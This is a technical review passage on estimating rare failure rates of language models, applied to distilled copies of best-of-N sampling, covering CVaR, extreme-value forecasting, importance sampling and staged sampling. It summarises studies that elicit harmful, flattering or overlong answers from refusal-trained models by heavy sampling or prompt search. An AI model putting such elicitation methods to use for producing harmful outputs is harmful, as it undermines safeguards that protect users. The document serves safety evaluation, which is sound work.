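A breakdown by type of input can only count failures that occur during the test. If a copy fails with probability p on each independent prompt, the probability of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate consistent with no observed failures at 95% confidence. A copy with no failures on 500 prompts could have a failure rate of about 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million uses.

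By the same formula, a tester needs about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Measuring the failure rate takes many more samples, because the relative standard error is about 1/√(expected number of failures). A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means 1 million samples at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10 million at 1 in 100,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) also calculate the 10 million figure in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*.

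Comparing two rare failure rates requires just as much sampling. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two passwords securely. Typically, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model failed in 2,000 samples each, so the test could not show whether fine-tuning had helped. Direct sampling needed a few hundred thousand responses to show that it had.

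### Defining a rare failure

For a copy of best-of-N, a useful definition of failure is that the reward model scores the copy's response at least t below the best-of-N response to the same prompt:

r(best-of-N response) − r(copy's response) ≥ t

The shortfalls in the previous section compared mean scores, but this event compares single responses, which are what users see.

The margin t has to be large, because even a perfect copy sometimes draws a poor response when best-of-N draws a good one. With N = 4 and normally distributed scores, a perfect copy falls short by at least three of the reference model's standard deviations on about one prompt in 670, and by at least five on fewer than one in a million. A tester can measure this background rate by running best-of-N twice on each prompt and comparing the results.

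Checking for the event on one prompt takes N + 1 responses, N from the reference model and one from the copy. With N = 16, checking 30,000 prompts takes 510,000 responses, although the 480,000 from the reference model can be reused to test later copies.

The estimators described below were developed to measure events such as harmful outputs, wrong answers in mathematics, insecure code and overlong responses, not departures from a reward model. They carry over only if the test prompts resemble those in real use and a program can give each response the same label, failure or not, every time. Best-of-N scores vary between draws, so the tester should draw one best-of-N response per prompt and keep its score as a fixed threshold. Each method also has its own conditions.

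### Rare inputs and rare responses

A copy with an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 might fail every time on one prompt in 10,000, or once in 10,000 attempts on every prompt. A test with 100 prompts and 1,000 responses to each would show about ten failures in the second case, but would have a 99% chance of showing none in the first. Sampling more responses per prompt helps in the second case, but the first requires more prompts or better-chosen ones.

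In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. When the team sampled 10,000 responses to each request from it, 74.0% received at least one harmful answer.

Kim and colleagues filled in templates for school mathematics problems with different names and numbers, and found that failures were concentrated on particular inputs. On one template, about 82% of the failures of the open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction in the problem was 2/7.

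Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise failure rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for others.

### CVaR and why its estimates are noisy

A failure rate ignores how bad each failure is. CVaR includes severity by averaging over the worst share α of cases. Suppose ten test prompts give these shortfalls:

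0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.7, 7.0

The mean is 1.0. The CVaR for the worst 10% is 7.0, and for the worst 20% it is (7.0 + 1.7)/2 = 4.35. The worst 25% consists of two and a half cases, so the third-largest shortfall gets half weight: (7.0 + 1.7 + 0.5 × 0.4)/2.5 = 3.56. An equivalent formula is

CVaR = q + (average of max(s − q, 0))/α

where s is a shortfall and q is the cutoff for the worst share α. With α = 0.25 and q = 0.4, it also gives 3.56.

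Dividing by α makes CVaR noisy. If the largest shortfall had been 3.0 instead of 7.0, the mean would have been 0.4 lower, but the CVaR for the worst 20% would have been 2.0 lower, five times as much. On 1,000 prompts, the CVaR for the worst 1% depends on only ten prompts. With one response per prompt, the estimate also tends to be too low, because small samples often miss the largest shortfalls.

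Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, reduce this noise by concentrating a fixed test budget on the cases that most affect CVaR. They first take a small pilot sample from every group of cases. They then estimate how much a single test's effect on CVaR varies within each group, and divide most of the remaining budget in proportion to that variation.

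They designed the method for processes with several steps, but the idea also applies to strata of prompts. Each stratum should get tests in proportion to its share of use times the standard deviation of max(s − q, 0) within it. Suppose this standard deviation is 0.05 on common prompts, which make up 98% of use, and 4 on the other 2%. The products are 0.049 and 0.08, so the rare prompts should get 62% of the tests. If the tester already knows these values, the variance of the estimate is about one nineteenth of what it would be with 2% of the tests on rare prompts.

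In practice, the pilot sample has to supply those values, and it can miss the outcomes that matter. On CliffWalking, a standard simulated navigation task, the method's mean squared error was 41% lower than when the budget was divided by how often the simulation visited each state, and 76% lower than when the same budget went to complete runs. The team also tested language models that repeatedly reviewed their own answers to multiple-choice questions. At six steps, the error was 38% higher than with an even split for one of the six models and 77% higher for another. Averaging the allocation with one based on visit frequency cut the error to less than a tenth of the even split's.

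A simpler allocation aimed at estimating the mean is sometimes as good or better. If only 0.5% of cases have any shortfall and α is 1%, the worst 1% includes every shortfall plus some zeros, so CVaR is exactly 100 times the mean. On financial questions, where errors were rare, the mean-based allocation had the lower estimation error in 15 of 16 settings. The same reasoning applies to a copy when the tester counts every shortfall below the margin as zero and large shortfalls are rarer than α.

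### Extrapolating from the largest observed risks

A test set that produces no failures can still contain evidence about them, because some prompts come closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measure the probability p that a response to each test prompt shows a given behaviour. They convert p to −log(−log p) and plot this against the logarithm of the share of prompts whose p is at least as high. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that the riskiest prompts should lie near a straight line. They fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

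The first two rows of the invented example below come from a test on 1,000 prompts. Each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −log p by two thirds, and the forecast assumes this pattern continues.

| Share of prompts with at least this risk | −log p | Probability of failure per response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 12.9% |

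The main tests used four Claude models and requests for dangerous information. The team used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the converted risks, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The team also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 responses.

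The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if most forecasts were within one, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. These large misses mainly involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a tester can compute without sampling. Low-scoring responses can be worded in many ways, so a tester checking a copy would have to estimate p by sampling many responses to each prompt. A smaller experiment with one model did this with 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and the forecasts were still accurate.

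The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Even when that assumption holds, if the ten riskiest test prompts are all ordinary questions, the line describes how risk grows among ordinary questions. It can't predict a separate problem with drug doses if the test includes no prompts about them.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to train models so that their rare failures can be forecast more accurately from ordinary tests. In a toy password game, this method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that directly minimised risk. Both methods lowered the worst-case risk by about the same amount. For a distilled policy or prompt, making departures from the reward model's preferences predictable could be almost as useful as making them smaller, but nobody has yet shown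 that the method works outside such simple settings.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the change by weighting each failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Suppose a copy fails once in 10,000 responses and an altered version of it fails once in ten. About 50 of 500 responses from the altered version will be failures. If their average weight is 0.001, the estimated failure rate for the copy is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the copy itself would contain no failures 95% of the time.

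Angell and colleagues use this method to estimate the probability of rare harmful responses to a fixed prompt. They estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and overall their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct estimates used 10,000 samples per prompt, in which an event of probability 1 in 10,000 appears about once, so they are a weak check at that level and can't check probabilities much below it. The method requires the model's weights and relies on another model to judge harm.

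For a copy, the main danger is that the altered version may not produce every kind of low-scoring response that the copy does. For example, half of the copy's failures might be vague answers and the other half answers in the wrong language. If the altered version almost never uses the wrong language, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate, and the sample will contain no sign of the error.

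Reichherzer and colleagues found evidence of this problem. Their method also starts from altered versions that fail more often, and it makes two estimates, one by reweighting the failures and one by extrapolating back to the real model. Reweighting was more accurate for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. For longer code with several possible failures, reweighting was sometimes far off, and extrapolation avoided the largest errors.

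Of the method's 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. It worked for failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, using around 1,000 labelled responses and a set of unlabelled ones, which are easier to obtain. It suits fine-tuned copies because it uses the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original. But it is meant for failures that fine-tuning made rarer, and fine-tuning may also have introduced new low-scoring responses in a copy.

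Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to inputs instead. They start with random values in a mathematics template, see which values appear in failures, and sample those values more often in the next round. After several rounds, they estimate the overall failure rate by reweighting the samples. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method matched the precision of random sampling with 156 times fewer model runs, the largest reduction they found. Among models with more than 99.9% accuracy, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

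Most of these failure rates were between 0.01% and 0.1%, well above the 0.001% implied by "five nines". The method also requires the probability of each input, which is easy to determine for a template with random numbers but difficult for real users' requests.

### Staged sampling

Staged sampling reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use it to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive responses. Their method, RARETRAP, works as follows:

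1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and measure the severity of each response, for example its length.
2. Set a threshold that the worst 10% reach.
3. Make small random changes to those 100 prompts, keeping a change only if the response still reaches the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts at this level.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new prompts until the threshold reaches the severity that counts as failure.

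Each completed threshold contributes a factor of 0.1 to the estimate, and the last factor is the share of the final set that fails. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and failure meant at least 6,000 tokens. About 23% of the final set failed, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or 2.3 in 10,000. This took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of direct samples would be expected to contain fewer than one failure.

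Across the tests, the method needed 200 to 3,700 evaluations. The team compared it with direct sampling in only four settings, where the average of five runs always fell within the margin of error. They do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events.

These estimates are not failure rates for real use. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and using a different model to construct them changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

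Staged sampling suits the shortfall event because a reward model gives a graded measure of severity. The method can move from a shortfall of 1 to 2 to 5, which a yes-or-no label would not allow. It works well only if severe shortfalls tend to lie near moderate ones. If the copy does well on all medical questions except those about one drug, small changes to moderately bad prompts may never produce a question about that drug. The changes must also produce prompts in the same proportions as real use, and there is no standard way to do that with ordinary text.

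Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested estimators on much rarer events. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, which happened at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The models had only one, two or four layers, so earlier researchers had been able to find the true rates by running more than 4 billion random inputs.

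Importance sampling over input text often found no examples of the rarest events and so estimated their probability as zero. A method that recombined parts of the model's internal activations tended to overestimate. Staged sampling on those activations was less biased, but its errors varied more from one token to another. Which method did best depended on how heavily overestimates were penalized relative to underestimates. For a copy whose failures could be dangerous, overestimating the failure rate may be better than underestimating it.

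The table compares the ranges in which the different methods have been checked.

| Work | What varies | Failure measured | Range checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts | Mostly harmful answers | 100 to 1,000 prompts, forecasting up to 500,000 |
| Angell and colleagues | Responses | Harmful, flattering or invented answers | Down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Responses | Mainly insecure code | Down to about 1 in 100,000 |
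| Kim and colleagues | Prompts | Wrong answers in mathematics | About 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts | Overlong or repetitive responses | Four settings |
| Parulekar and Liu | Prompts | A particular next token | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, very small models |

### Training against low-scoring responses

Developers can also try to make low-scoring responses rarer. Ordinary reinforcement learning becomes less effective at this as it succeeds, because it learns from the policy's own samples, which contain fewer and fewer bad responses. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find low-scoring responses that the policy could still produce. They then lower the policy's probability of producing those responses while continuing to train it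 for high reward.

In a toy test with two-token responses, the total probability of a bad response can be calculated exactly. The training method RePULSe made this probability much lower than ordinary training did, with almost the same average reward.

The larger tests of RePULSe used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, and a response counted as bad if its reward-model score was below a fixed threshold. This measure is closer to the shortfall event than a count of harmful outputs would be, though a fixed threshold ignores differences in score levels between prompts. RePULSe gave better trade-offs between the rate of bad responses and the average reward after the KL penalty, but with the smaller model it did so only where bad responses were already relatively rare.

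RePULSe also needs about twice as many samples per training step, so the main comparisons gave it half as many updates. With a weaker KL penalty, where training takes longer to level off, it did much worse than ordinary training with twice the updates.

Another approach is to train for CVaR instead of the mean. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained for the worst 10% of responses to each prompt with policies trained for the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training. The table shows results for Pythia-70M, a very small model. Higher scores are better, and each task has its own scale.

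| Task | Trained for | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Positive film reviews | Worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Harmless answers | Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Harmless answers | Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Non-toxic text | Worst 10% | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Non-toxic text | Worst 90% | −0.292 | −0.094 |

Training for the worst 10% greatly improved the low end on all three tasks. It lowered the broader average only for film reviews, by 0.10, where the standard deviation between training runs was about 0.25. Any loss in average performance may therefore be small, although the table omits the average over all responses. Liu and colleagues also trained a single policy with an adjustable level of caution, which did about as well as policies trained separately for each level.

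This objective takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. It targets rare responses, but a rare type of prompt has little influence on the result. A copy that fails every time on 1% of prompts could therefore score well.

Training a copy against low scores need not make it less faithful to best-of-N, because best-of-N seldom returns low-scoring responses. Best-of-16 returns a response from the bottom half of the reference model's score distribution only once in 65,536 attempts on average. If the copy is meant to reproduce the RLHF solution or the reward model's preference strengths, extra training against low scores changes what the copy is trained to match.

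### When the reward model is unreliable

The reward model may also be least reliable on rare inputs, because its training data contain few similar examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that ordinary reward models do not indicate when their scores are unreliable, and that policies drift during training towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

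A large shortfall may therefore be an error by the reward model. Suppose the copy writes a much worse response than best-of-N on 1 prompt in 10,000, and the reward model's scores wrongly show an equally large gap on 1 in 1,000. About 10 in 11 measured failures would then be scoring errors. Methods that search for the largest shortfalls will find these errors too, and training the copy to correct them could teach it to avoid good responses.

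The paper proposes a reward model that predicts a range for each score as well as a single value. A tester could use these ranges to separate shortfalls that clearly exceed the uncertainty from those that don't, and ask people to check a sample of each. The first group would still count as departures from the reward model, but people might judge some of the copy's responses better than the ones best-of-N chose.
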